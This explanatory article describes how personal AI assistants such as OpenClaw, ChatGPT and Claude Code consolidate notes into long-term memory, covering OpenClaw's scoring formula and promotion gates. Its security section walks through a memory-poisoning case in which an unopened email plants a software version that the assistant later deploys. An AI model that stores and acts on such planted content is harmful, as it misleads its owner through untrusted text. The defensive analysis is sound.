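# How personal AI assistants consolidate daily notes into long-term memory, and what this means for security

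## What is memory consolidation in a personal AI assistant?

Memory consolidation is a background process in which a personal AI assistant distils its recent notes or conversations into a small long-term memory that it uses in later conversations. A personal AI assistant here means a program that connects a large language model to one person's messages, files and accounts, and works for them over weeks and months. ChatGPT is the best-known product with such a memory. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that spread quickly in early 2026 and that people use through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its memory is easier to inspect than ChatGPT's because it consists largely of ordinary text files. OpenClaw and several other products call consolidation "dreaming".

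### Why a model needs stored text

A language model produces each response from the text in its context window, which is all the text it can read at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Training fixes the model's internal parameters, and ordinary conversation does not change them. A session is one continuous run of conversation or work with its own context window, and when it ends, the model retains nothing from it. For Tuesday's session to use something from Monday's, a program must save it on Monday and put it back into the window on Tuesday. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* puts it this way: "there is no hidden state". ChatGPT's first memory feature worked the same way. According to the programmer Willison (2024), OpenAI gave the model a tool for writing down short pieces of information, and the software placed that text in the context of later conversations.

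The obvious remedy is to store every word and load all of it again, but the text may not fit in the model's context window. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lists the windows of common models as of January 2024. GPT-4 as first released could take about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 140 short messages by the paper's estimate. Windows have grown a great deal since then, and OpenClaw's *Compaction* has a worked example with a million tokens, so space is less of a problem than it was. But an assistant that reads web pages and documents all day will eventually fill a million tokens too. Loading everything also takes more computation, because the model has to take account of the whole window whenever it responds, and in the standard transformer design the computation grows with the square of the window's length.

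A full record can distract a language model even when it is short enough for the model to read. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built a simulated town of 25 characters, each driven by a language model and each with a complete log of its experiences. They noted that the full log was too long for the model and could also distract it. Summarising everything did not help either. They asked Isabella, who works in the town's café, what she was passionate about. Using a summary of all her experiences, she gave a bland answer about collaborations and cleanliness in the café. When given a few relevant records instead, she said more specifically that she liked making people feel welcome and was planning a Valentine's Day party.

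Notes also go out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a typical failure of older memory systems, in which a user in Singapore asks for a dinner recommendation, flies home, and still gets restaurants in Singapore weeks later. A log that only grows will also come to contradict itself, because the user's old address stays in it alongside the new one. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* claims that models reliably answer from the outdated value when a system just appends each new preference to the earlier ones.

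The system therefore has to choose what to keep, merge what overlaps and retire what is no longer true. In doing so, it can archive a critical fact so thoroughly that the model has no sign the fact exists, which the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls "memory blindness".

### The layers of memory over one week

Hanne, a hypothetical translator, uses OpenClaw with its default settings. On Monday she asks it to find a train for Wednesday and mentions that one of her publishers accepts manuscripts only in its own template. The session's context contains her messages, the assistant's replies and the timetable it fetched. The software also keeps a transcript, a stored record of the session's messages, tool calls and tool results. (A tool call is a request from the model to the software, for instance to open a web page.) The assistant writes one line about the train and another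 about the template in a daily note, a file dated Monday.

The session expires at four the next morning, the default in OpenClaw's *Session management*. Monday's conversation is no longer in the context window, but the transcript and the note are still on the disk. On Tuesday Hanne asks how the publisher wants the manuscript, and the assistant searches its notes and finds the template rule in Monday's note. Her questions on Wednesday and Thursday lead back to the same line. The scheduled consolidation runs at three on Friday morning, the default hour in OpenClaw's *Dreaming*. It copies the template rule into the standing memory file, MEMORY.md, which is called promotion. It leaves the line about the train in the daily note because no later search used it. When Hanne opens a new session on Friday, the rule is in the context window before she types anything.

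That last step sets the standing memory file apart from the other layers. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* lists the files that the software inserts on the first turn of a new session, and MEMORY.md is one of them. The software inserts daily notes only when the user opens a session by typing `/new` or `/reset` alone, and then only today's and yesterday's.

| Layer | What it holds | When the model sees it |
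|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md | Operating instructions, persona, name | First turn of every new session |
| USER.md | The owner's profile and preferences | First turn of every new session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | First turn of every new session |
| Daily notes | What happened on each day | After a bare `/new` or `/reset` (two most recent days); otherwise through a search |
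| Transcripts | Every message, tool call and result | Only through a search |

OpenClaw withholds USER.md or MEMORY.md if its records mark the file as untrusted, and shortens the inserted copy if the file exceeds its budget. Assistants differ in how soon a change takes effect. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, the company's assistant Hermes assembles its context when a session starts, so a new entry doesn't appear until the next session. OpenClaw refreshes the eligible files on each turn, so even a session that has been open for days picks up last night's changes.

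### Saving, compaction and consolidation

Three processes turn conversation into shorter text, and it is easy to take one for another.

An assistant can save a memory during the conversation. For example, when Hanne says "remember that I like short replies", the assistant writes this to a file. At first, ChatGPT's saved memories depended on strong cues like this one. According to Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?*, the Claude app saves topics without such a cue, and does so during the chat instead of summarising it afterwards. A saved memory is separate from the conversation it came from. OpenAI warns in *Memory in ChatGPT* that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it.

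When a session nears the limit of its context window, compaction makes room by replacing the older messages with a summary and leaving recent ones unchanged. In OpenClaw's example, this happens at 750,000 tokens in a one-million-token window. The transcript still has every message, but from the next turn the model receives the summary instead of the older ones. The summary is used only in that session. Compaction gets confused with memory because OpenClaw, just before compacting, runs a silent turn that prompts the model to write anything important into the daily note. That note is separate from the summary and outlasts the session.

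Consolidation happens outside the conversation, usually on a schedule, and covers many sessions at once. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces dreaming for developers who run agents on the company's platform, and defines it as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and existing memories, extracts patterns and curates the result. Dreaming can find patterns that no single session would show, such as a recurring question. While the user is away, it can also merge or replace entries that earlier sessions relied on.

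### From reflection to scheduled consolidation

The idea goes back at least to "Generative Agents" (Park et al., 2023), which described a simulated town whose characters had trouble drawing conclusions from raw observations. When Klaus, a student, was asked which acquaintance he would most like to spend an hour with, he chose a dormitory neighbour he met often but only in passing. The paper therefore added a step called reflection. The model scored each new observation for importance, from 1 to 10. Whenever the scores of the latest events totalled more than 150, which happened two or three times in a simulated day, the software showed the model the 100 most recent records and asked for three questions that those records could answer. It then retrieved the relevant memories for each question and asked the model for general insights, each with the numbers of the records that supported it. The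 software saved these insights in the log as new memories, with pointers to their evidence. With reflection added, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research. Later products also select and generalise, and some of them cite their evidence.

Packer and colleagues based MemGPT on how operating systems manage memory. An operating system makes a computer's memory seem larger to programs by moving data between fast memory and disk. MemGPT treated the context window as the fast memory and outside databases as the disk. When the window was about 70% full, the software warned the model, which could then save important information by calling a function. When the window was full, the software removed a batch of messages, added their content to a running summary and kept the originals in a database that the model could search.

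"MemGPT: Towards LLMs as Operating Systems" tested its design with questions about five earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% of the questions correctly when it had only a summary of those conversations, and 92.5% when MemGPT let it search the full history. The gap mostly reflects information lost in summarising, rather than the size of the context window. Five conversations of about a dozen messages each would have fitted easily into GPT-4 Turbo's window, yet that model did hardly better from the summary (35.3%, against 93.4% with MemGPT). Consolidation is also a kind of summarising, so it can lose information in the same way.

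*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced that OpenAI had begun testing memory with a small group of users in February 2024. At the end of April, OpenAI opened saved memories to all Plus subscribers outside Europe and Korea. ChatGPT wrote these notes during chats, and they became outdated. In April 2025, OpenAI added its first version of dreaming, a background process that curates memories from past chats. Anthropic followed with a preview for developers in May 2026, and by late 2026 OpenClaw ran consolidation by default.

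Some names for memory consolidation in AI assistants come from sleep. *Claude Managed Agents*, an independent guide to Anthropic's platform, compares the process, called dreaming, to the consolidation of memories that begin in the hippocampus, the part of the brain that first takes up new experiences. OpenClaw names the phases of its nightly run light, REM and deep. The comparison helps explain why the work happens while the assistant is not busy answering, why there is a quick temporary store and a slower lasting one, and why whatever recurs is more likely to be kept. It is limited, though, because sleep changes the brain, while consolidation edits a document and leaves the model unchanged. The original notes and transcripts can remain after the run, so a person can compare the result with its sources. OpenClaw's owner can read the document in a text editor, correct a line or schedule the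 process every six hours. Other people's words can also end up in the document, which raises the question of security.

### Who can write to the file

Much of what an assistant reads is outside content, such as emails, web pages and group chat posts, that neither the user nor the assistant wrote. Prompt injection is text in outside content that a model treats as an instruction, such as a sentence in a web page that directs the assistant to forward a file. Without memory, the effect normally ends with the session. Memory poisoning means causing an assistant to store false or harmful content that affects later sessions. It can begin with a prompt injection, but doesn't have to. Provenance is the record of whether a memory came from the user, the assistant or outside content. Without that record, a stranger's claim and the user's own statement look alike once they are stored in the same file.

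*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an everyday case. An assistant checks its owner's email on a heartbeat, a scheduled run that needs no message from the user. One email, apparently from a colleague, recommends a particular version of some software. The owner never opens it. Days later, the owner asks the assistant to deploy the software, and the assistant picks that version because the recommendation was saved to its memory. The email contained no instruction to the assistant and no malicious code, so a filter that looks for either would not have caught it.

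The central security question is who can write to a file that every later session trusts. The owner, the assistant and the consolidation process can. Anyone whose text the assistant reads may also be able to write to it indirectly, if that text survives the steps in between. Zhang and colleagues worked with the January 2026 version of OpenClaw. The project has since barred heartbeat sessions from feeding its automatic consolidation. It also now stores a label of origin for each piece of memory outside the text, so a sentence claiming to come from the owner cannot change the label. According to OpenClaw's *Provenance*, even with these exclusions, a tool with the necessary access can still write to the files directly.

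## How does an assistant turn a day's notes into a standing memory file?

OpenClaw has the best-documented consolidation process of any open assistant. Its developers publish the schedule, the scoring weights and the checks on the finished file, so a reader can trace a line from a daily note to MEMORY.md and see why it was added. They changed the design several times during 2026, and the description below is of the process as it worked in late November.

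OpenClaw starts a consolidation run every night at three, listed in its *Memory configuration reference* as `0 3 * * *`, the notation of the Unix scheduler cron. Each run has three phases, always in the same order. The light phase collects recent material and removes duplicates. The REM phase then looks for themes. Finally, the deep phase ranks the candidates, rejects those below certain minimums and writes the rest to MEMORY.md. Only the deep phase writes to that file. If someone runs several OpenClaw agents, each agent's memory gets its own run.

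The language model does less of this work than the word "dreaming" suggests. Ordinary code scores the candidates and decides which may go on. The model then works out how the remaining candidates fit with what MEMORY.md already contains. In July 2026, OpenClaw justified this division by saying that unreliable curation at the moment of writing is what degrades memory systems, so code should set the limits and the model should use its judgement within them. Code also gives the same result for the same input, and the owner can look up why a particular note was rejected. But the code doesn't understand the note, and scores it mostly on how often and how well searches have found it.

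### From notes to candidates

According to OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, the light phase takes in the daily notes, conversation transcripts and a record of past searches. Whenever the assistant searches its notes, the software records which snippets the search returned, and this record largely determines what gets promoted later. In the light phase, the software removes duplicates and stages the remaining lines, keeping them as candidates in a database separate from MEMORY.md. It ignores transcripts of heartbeats and other automatic runs, and it strips out text that originally came from memory.

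Transcripts can contain things nobody wants in a permanent file, such as a password the user pasted into the chat. In July 2026, OpenClaw stated that it redacted personal and sensitive content before this process read a transcript. By November that statement was gone, and OpenClaw said the software does not mask secrets at this stage. A password can therefore become a candidate for MEMORY.md, though it would still have to get through the deep phase to be added.

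The owner can also feed in older conversations. OpenClaw's *Memory*, the reference for its memory commands, describes a backfill that by default processes up to 92 days of history, oldest first. The backfill only stages candidates, which enter the standing memory file if a later promotion step selects them.

In the REM phase, the software summarises themes and recurring ideas in the recent material. OpenClaw's example of what the whole nightly run can pick up is a programmer who meets the same software build problem in three separate sessions. The workaround is worth remembering only because the problem recurred. The REM summaries do not go into MEMORY.md and affect it only through a small bonus in the score, which limits the harm a mistaken theme can do. Some themes evidently were poor, since the release notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* list a filter for "junk topics" in this phase.

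The owner can read about this process in DREAMS.md, where a model writes a short diary entry about each night that produced useful material. OpenClaw does not use the diary as a source for promotion, so a detail the model made up there should not become a memory the following night.

### The score and the three gates

The deep phase gives each candidate a score, which is a weighted sum of six signals plus the bonus from the earlier phases:

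**score = 0.30 × relevance + 0.24 × frequency + 0.15 × query diversity + 0.15 × recency + 0.10 × recurrence + 0.06 × richness + phase bonus**

Relevance is how well the snippet matched, on average, the searches that found it. Frequency is the number of short-term signals the snippet has gathered from searches and from the nightly reading of the notes. Query diversity is the number of different searches that found the snippet, counting only those in interactive sessions. Recency falls as time passes. Recurrence, which OpenClaw calls "consolidation", measures whether the snippet came up on several days. Richness depends on how many concept tags the software can derive from the snippet and its file path.

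The weights add up to 1, so if each signal runs from 0 to 1, as the size of the gates implies, the score before the bonus does too. OpenClaw sets a half-life of 14 days for recency and a maximum age of 30 days for candidates. In its first two weeks, a snippet's recency drops from 1 to 0.5, which lowers its score by only 0.075 points. The phase bonus also fades with time, and the documentation describes it as small but gives no figure.

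A candidate must then pass three gates:

- a score of at least 0.75
- at least three recalls
- at least three different queries

A candidate has to pass every check, so a high score cannot make up for a missing recall. Candidates that the software has labelled as coming from outside content are removed from the ranking before these checks.

The formula strongly favours repetition. Frequency, query diversity and recurrence all measure it in some form, and together they carry 0.49 of the weight. A note that scores zero on all three can reach at most 0.51 before the bonus, however recent and relevant it is. None of the six signals measures how much harm forgetting a note would do. OpenClaw does give entries an importance value from 1 to 10, much like the scores in "Generative Agents", but only after promoting them, for use in later searches.

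OpenClaw is designed to keep memories that have proved useful, regardless of how confidently the notes are worded. This is a sensible protection against notes in which the assistant exaggerates the importance of a passing remark. But a search is only a rough sign of usefulness, because the assistant doesn't need to search for what is already in its context window. OpenClaw has it answer directly when the conversation or the standing files contain the answer. A rule that the assistant applies every hour in one long session may therefore gather few recalls, while a trivial fact that it looks up each time gathers many. OpenClaw's documentation does not report a test of the weights, so it is hard to know how often this goes wrong.

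### An example with two notes

The formula works well for Hanne's note about the publisher's template, which searches found on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Suppose she also mentioned a walnut allergy on Monday, and the assistant recorded it in the same daily note. A search found the allergy on Tuesday, when she asked where to have lunch, but it has not come up since.

The table shows how the two notes might score at three on Friday morning. The weights are OpenClaw's and the signal values are invented.

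| Signal | Weight | Template rule: value | Points | Allergy: value | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.255 | 0.70 | 0.210 |
| Frequency | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.168 | 0.20 | 0.048 |
| Query diversity | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.105 | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| Recency | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.147 | 0.88 | 0.132 |
| Recurrence | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.070 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Richness | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.036 | 0.50 | 0.030 |
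| **Score before bonus** | | | **0.781** | | **0.460** |

The template rule passes every gate and the allergy passes none:

| Gate | Minimum | Template rule | Allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.75 | 0.78, passes | 0.46, fails |
| Recalls | 3 | 3, passes | 1, fails |
| Different queries | 3 | 3, passes | 1, fails |

The template rule only narrowly qualifies for promotion. If Hanne had needed it only twice, or had asked three identical questions, which count as one query, it would have stayed in the daily note whatever its score. If she had asked three different questions but all on Thursday afternoon, its recurrence might have been 0.10 instead of 0.70. That would lower its score to 0.72, and promotion would then depend on the phase bonus.

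The allergy is the more serious fact, but it is far from qualifying for promotion. Even with perfect values for relevance, recency and richness, it would score only about 0.60. The note is still on disk, but the assistant has to search to find it. OpenClaw also lets a memory that the user asks the assistant to save go straight into the standing files without scoring, and its standard instructions encourage the assistant to record lasting facts as it works. So whether Hanne's allergy is in the context window next month depends mainly on whether the assistant saved it to the standing files on Monday, because the nightly run is unlikely to make up for an omission.

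An owner who wonders why a note has not made it into the file can run `openclaw memory promote-explain "walnuts"`, which prints the score breakdown for a matching candidate. The command `openclaw memory promote` ranks the current candidates and changes nothing unless the owner adds `--apply`.

### Rewriting the file

The software rereads Monday's note before writing anything. If Hanne has deleted the line about the template since the ranking, the software skips it. It also limits each snippet to an estimated 160 tokens, or very roughly 120 English words, so it may leave out the end of a long note.

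The next step requires an understanding of language, so the software sends the model the current MEMORY.md and the candidates that passed. Each candidate comes with its origin, the kind of session, the time it was observed and a reference to its lines in the daily note. Some also have a supersession key, a label that links successive versions of the same fact. The model has no tools during this step, so it can't open a web page, send a message or edit the file itself.

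The model returns a list of operations. An addition creates a new entry. A merge joins a candidate with an entry that covers the same point. A supersession retires an entry that the candidate has made obsolete. For example, if MEMORY.md still had last year's rule that the publisher accepts any Word document, the template rule should replace it.

Code then carries out these decisions. It builds the new file from the snippets in the notes and preserves the entries that no operation concerns. Hanne's new entry might look like this (the wording and the values are invented, the format follows OpenClaw's):

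```
- Publisher accepts manuscripts only in its own template.
  Source: memory/2026-11-16.md#L4-L4
  <!-- trigger: manuscript, template --> <!-- importance: 7 -->
```

The source line points to line 4 of Monday's note. The trigger phrases and the importance value help OpenClaw find the entry later.

In the design that OpenClaw described in July 2026, the model wrote the whole revised file itself, so it could alter an entry it had no reason to touch or add a detail that was in none of the notes. By November, OpenClaw no longer let the model write the wording. The model can still make bad decisions, such as retiring a rule that remains in force, but it has fewer ways to introduce a false statement of its own.

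The software accepts the new version only under these conditions:

- The model's reply has the expected structure.
- The new file has lost no more than 25% of the earlier entries.
- Every promoted candidate still has its source reference.
- The file fits the size budget for text that OpenClaw inserts at the start of a session.

The 25% limit prevents one bad nightly run from emptying the file. With 20 entries, a run may remove five, and the software rejects a version that removes six. With only three entries, removing one already exceeds the limit, so the software may reject even a justified replacement in a new MEMORY.md. The limit protects much less against gradual or selective loss. It applies to each run separately, so five runs that each removed a quarter of the entries would leave about 24% of the original ones. A run can also remove the most important entry from a long file if it removes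 little else. Owners can set a stricter limit.

The source reference lets Hanne open the note and compare it with the entry. This comparison doesn't show whether the note was correct, so a false statement with a proper reference also passes.

If the model is unavailable or its rewrite fails a check, the software uses an older, simpler method and appends the promoted entries to the existing file. This saves the new facts but doesn't merge or retire anything, so an outdated rule can stay next to its replacement until a later rewrite succeeds. When the software needs to make room for the new entries, it removes whole sections that earlier runs generated, within the same 25% limit, but keeps any section to which the owner has attached a handwritten comment.

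The owner might also be editing the file during the rewrite at three in the morning. According to OpenClaw's July description, immediately before replacing the file, the software compares it with the version it started from. If anything has changed, it skips that night's rewrite and appends to the file instead. It also saves the previous version before each rewrite.

Some of these precautions seem to be responses to actual faults. OpenClaw's August release includes a fix that preserves the owner's notes when the software shortens MEMORY.md, and another that restores the file after a fallback write fails halfway. Earlier builds could presumably lose text in either situation.

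### What changed between April and November 2026

In early April 2026, OpenClaw's *Dreaming (experimental)* described a feature that was off by default and used only four signals. It was still off by default in July, but release 2026.8.1 switched it on for everyone who had not disabled it. Guides from the spring and early summer are therefore out of date on several points. The last row of the table applies each set of rules to Hanne's template note, using the same invented signal values.

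| | Early April 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Off, experimental | Off | On |
| Signals | Four | Six | Six |
| Gates for the nightly run (score, recalls, queries) | 0.75, 3, 2 | 0.80, 3, 3 | 0.75, 3, 3 |
| How it writes | Appends | Appends | Rewrites, appends as a fallback |
| Template note | 0.79, promoted | 0.78, not promoted | 0.78, promoted |

The April formula weighted frequency and relevance at 0.35 each, and query diversity and recency at 0.15 each. In July, the nightly run would have left the template rule in the daily note because its score was 0.02 too low. Hanne could still have promoted it by hand that day, because the July version of OpenClaw's *Memory* listed looser gates for the manual command (0.75, 3 and 2). Since then, the nightly run and the manual command have used the same values. The score gate probably came down with the August release,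 whose notes mention "calibrated defaults" for promotion.

The comparison is approximate because OpenClaw also redefined one of the signals, query diversity. That signal counted distinct "query intents" in April, combinations of query and day in July, and distinct interactive queries in November. The same question asked on three different days might have counted as three in July but would count as one now.

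Some names have also changed meaning. In April, "rem" and "deep" were modes the owner could choose, which ran every six and every twelve hours and had their own gates. They are now phases of a single run, and the owner can't select them. Documents written only a few months apart can disagree. A diagram in the July description of the architecture shows consolidation writing to both USER.md and MEMORY.md, whereas in November long-term promotion writes only to MEMORY.md. In July, the software also relied on the assistant's heartbeat to set up the nightly job, so the run might never have started on an installation without a working heartbeat. OpenClaw has since removed that dependency.

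Early versions could use up an owner's model allowance without producing much of use. *Dreaming*, a page on the hobbyist site Ash Foundry (2026), follows one installation through several days in April. After the first night there was no sign that the process had run. By 12 April it was writing candidates and themes into the daily notes, most of them noisy and low-confidence. Two days later the site reported that the background runs had produced files of more than two megabytes, used up the owner's OpenAI allowance and then hit Google Gemini's rate limits, and dreaming was switched off. This is only one installation in the first weeks of an experimental feature. The dated entries also carry the names of Gemini models, so the assistant may have diagnosed the problem itself.

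OpenClaw has since changed several things the site complained about. The phases now write their reports to separate files by default, which keeps them out of the daily notes the next run reads. The diary gets one entry a night, whereas in July each phase could start its own model call. The model calls run at background priority, and the owner can limit how many run at once.

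## How do the main assistants differ?

An OpenClaw owner can open MEMORY.md, trace a line back to its daily note and look up the score that led to its promotion. ChatGPT, Claude Code and Letta each offer only part of this. Their consolidation processes read different material and start for different reasons. Most of these processes change the memory directly, but one of Anthropic's writes a new version that a developer can reject. The user may see the memory itself or only a summary, and the original conversations may be kept indefinitely or for a month. These differences determine how easily someone can notice a mistake in the memory and whether any source remains to check it against.

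### ChatGPT

The first version of ChatGPT's dreaming, from April 2025, worked alongside saved memories because, as OpenAI admits, it was never good enough to replace them. On 4 June 2026 (the date given in AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*), OpenAI announced a new architecture built on dreaming. It was available first to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States.

The new system can revise a memory because time has passed. For example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. OpenClaw's nightly run retires an entry when a newer note makes it obsolete, so a plan that nobody mentions again can still be listed as upcoming after its date has passed.

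OpenAI evaluates memory against three goals: carrying useful facts forward, following preferences and staying current. For the first, a test might ask what to buy for "my photography setup" and check whether the reply fits the camera the user described in an earlier chat. For the second, it might check whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. The third uses questions whose right answer depends on how much time has passed. OpenAI published the results as charts, and news sites reported the figures:

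| Goal | 2024: saved memories | 2025: first dreaming added | 2026: new architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry facts forward | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Follow preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Stay current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Seven of the nine figures are in The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. The 2025 score for preferences comes from razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background*, and the 2024 score for staying current comes from AI Tool Briefing. These two sources are weaker, but their other figures match The Decoder's.

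On all three goals, the bigger gain came in 2025, when OpenAI first added dreaming. This is decent evidence that consolidation helps, but OpenAI didn't say whether the same language model answered the questions each time, and a better model could raise the scores with no change in the memory. The tests also cover the whole process from conversation to reply, so a wrong answer could mean that ChatGPT never saved the fact or that it saved the fact but didn't use it. None of the three goals concerns provenance.

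Dreaming takes a lot of computation because it has to process the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, including many who will never ask about anything it saves. In June 2026, OpenAI said it had cut the computation needed to serve free users about fivefold, and that it could not practically have offered them dreaming otherwise. Paying users got more memory capacity, twice as much according to AI Tool Briefing.

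Users can review all this on a memory summary page, which The Decoder describes as a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. They can add information, choose "Make a correction", or choose "Don't mention this again". For more detail, they have to ask ChatGPT. Because the page is only a summary, a detail missing from it may still be in memory. "Don't mention this again" tells ChatGPT not to bring something up, but may not delete it. Users who suspect that ChatGPT has stored something false can look for it on the page and correct it there, but they cannot open the underlying text to confirm that it is gone.

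### Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, works directly on the files of a software project. Its memory consists of plain text files that the user can read, edit and delete. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the system as of September 2026. The feature, called auto memory, is on by default, and each project gets its own memory folder on the user's machine.

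Claude writes the notes itself while it works. It saves four kinds: facts about the user, corrections the user has made, project decisions and deadlines, and pointers to outside information such as an issue tracker. It leaves out anything it can work out from the code, since a note about the code would soon be out of date.

The main file is called MEMORY.md, as in OpenClaw, but here it is an index. Each memory has its own file and one line in the index. At the start of a session, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever comes first. Claude opens the other files when it needs them. If a memory's line falls beyond the limit, Claude starts the session with no sign that the memory exists.

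The consolidation that Anthropic documents is a response to this limit. The software checks the index's size each time Claude writes to it. Near the limit, it reminds Claude to shorten the lines, move details into the separate files, and merge or drop stale entries. Above the limit, it still saves the new text but returns an error telling Claude to rewrite the index. Consolidation therefore happens in the middle of a session, whenever the index fills up. OpenClaw instead uses a model call that has no tools and receives only the memory file and the candidates. In Claude Code, the model deciding what to drop may also have a long debugging session and several web pages in its context window, any of which could influence what it drops.

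When Claude rewrites a memory file that has a metadata header, the software records the time in a field called `modified`. An old fact therefore gets a new date if Claude merges another one into the same file, although Anthropic presents the date as a sign of how current the fact is. The field also doesn't record where the fact came from.

Claude Code may have a background consolidation pass too, but what is known about it comes from reverse engineering and not from Anthropic. *How Claude Dreams*, an analysis of the program's code, describes a module called autoDream. It runs only if at least 24 hours have passed since the last run, at least five sessions have been active in that time, and no other copy of the program is already consolidating the same project. A second instance of the model then works through four phases:

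1. It looks over the memory folder and its index.
2. It gathers new information, first from daily logs, then by finding memories that no longer match the code, and as a last resort by searching transcripts for particular words.
3. It merges related memories, corrects outdated ones, and replaces expressions such as "last week" with dates.
4. It trims the index to under 200 lines and resolves contradictions.

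This instance can read any file but can edit only the memory folder, so a bad run cannot damage the project's code.

It is unclear how many people have this feature. *Does Claude Code Need Sleep*, another reverse-engineering account, reports the same thresholds of 24 hours and five sessions. It also reports that the feature was off by default and controlled by a setting on Anthropic's servers that users could not change. Around version 2.1.83, in 2026, the software company Tessl reported that users could see a switch for the feature but that no command started it. In late November 2026, when Claude Code was past version 2.1.330, the memory section of Anthropic's settings reference listed a switch for auto memory but none for a background pass.

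If autoDream does run, it edits the memory in place. *How Claude Dreams* accepts that the model may add details that were in none of the notes, or make a correct detail wrong, but argues that this does little lasting harm because the next run examines the same files again. That seems too optimistic, because the next run starts from the altered text and needs some independent record of the truth to find the error. For facts about the project, the code may be such a record. For something the user once said, it is probably a transcript, which autoDream searches only as a last resort. According to Anthropic's November 2026 guide to Claude Code's files, the program deletes most transcripts after 30 days by default but keeps the memory files. (Transcripts of sessions in Anthropic's desktop app can stay longer.) If a run changes a deadline from the 12th to the 21st and nobody notices for a month,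 the wrong date may be the only one left.

### Anthropic's Dreams for developers

Anthropic offers a more cautious design to developers who build agents on its Managed Agents platform. Anthropic's *Dreams*, as of mid-November 2026, describes a job that takes an existing memory store and 1 to 100 session transcripts and produces a second store, with duplicates merged and contradicted entries replaced with the latest value. The job leaves the original store unchanged. The developer can attach the new store to future sessions, or delete it and keep using the old one.

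A dream starts when the developer's program requests one, and usually takes a few minutes to a few hours. The developer chooses the model and can add instructions, such as to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes. These instructions guide the whole synthesis, but asking for a change to one particular sentence usually doesn't work, so Anthropic recommends making small corrections directly in the new store. The cost rises roughly in proportion to the number and length of the transcripts.

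This design leaves the best evidence trail of any described here. The old and new stores exist side by side, and the source transcripts remain until the developer deletes them. The dream also runs as a session, with a transcript of what it read and wrote. A developer who finds a strange entry can therefore look for the conversation it came from.

But this protection only works if someone reviews the new store before it is used. A program can attach every new store automatically, in which case a bad one takes effect just as if the process had edited the memory in place. Comparing the old and new stores may also be tedious, because the process reorganises the material as well as correcting it. The reviewer is the developer, and the person whose conversations went into the store may never see either version. As of November 2026, the feature was still a research preview.

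### Sleep-time compute and Letta

The designs so far use the time between conversations mainly to tidy up notes. *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) proposes another use for that time, in which the model studies the available material before the user asks anything and writes down conclusions that are likely to be useful.

Normally a model receives a question *q* and some background material *c* together, and does all its reasoning while the user waits. In the paper's notation, this is *T_B(q, c) → a*, where *a* is the answer and *B* is the amount of computation allowed. Sleep-time compute adds an earlier step, *S(c) → c′*, in which the model rewrites the material to include its own inferences. Answering the question then becomes *T_b(q, c′) → a*, where *b* can be much smaller than *B* because some of the reasoning is already done.

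One of the paper's examples comes from AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. Given only these rules, a model could work out during sleep time that Bob can force a win exactly when the number of tokens leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 after division by five. If the model is then asked for how many stack sizes up to 2024 Bob can force a win, it only has to count them, which gives 404 + 405 = 809.

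Lin and colleagues split existing mathematics problems, 7,500 from grade school and 60 from AIME, into background and question in this way. With preparation, models needed about a fifth of the computation at question time to reach the same accuracy, although OpenAI's o1 model gained little. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the grade-school problems and 18% on AIME. But when models had plenty of computation at question time, preparation made results on the grade-school problems slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the extra conclusions distracted the model, since many were irrelevant to the question.

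Whether preparation saves money depends on how many questions follow. The paper assumes that a token costs ten times as much while the user waits, because fast responses need more expensive computing. If preparation takes *s* tokens and *N* questions follow, the average cost per question is

**s / N + 10b**

compared with 10*B* without preparation. Preparation is therefore cheaper when *N* is greater than *s* / (10(*B* − *b*)). Suppose it takes 12,000 tokens and reduces each answer from 1,000 tokens to 200 (the numbers are invented). It pays for itself from the second question. In the experiments, the average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower with ten questions about the same material than with one.

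Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the material. This suggests it would help an assistant whose owner asks about the same projects every week more than one that gets a different kind of request each day. The paper also tested a more realistic programming task, in which an agent explored a codebase in advance and then identified the files that a new feature would change. The saving was smaller there, about 1.5-fold at best. With a large budget, the agent did better without preparation, perhaps because the prepared agent had explored more files and so edited too many.

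Applying these results to memories about a person is risky. The background in a mathematics problem is true and the conclusions follow from it, but what a user says in passing is often incomplete, so conclusions drawn from it are guesses. Under the paper's instructions for the preparation step, the model must draw every logical conclusion and potential hypothesis it can, give new information priority over old, and, when uncertain, replace old facts with the most likely new ones. If Hanne asked twice about flats in Lisbon, a model following these instructions might record that she was moving there, when she was only checking a detail in a novel she was translating.

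Part of the saving comes from not rechecking the notes. At the lowest effort setting, the instructions told the model not to recompute anything already in memory. At the highest, they told it to check the notes and recompute any numbers before using them. An assistant that skips these checks will repeat any mistakes in its notes.

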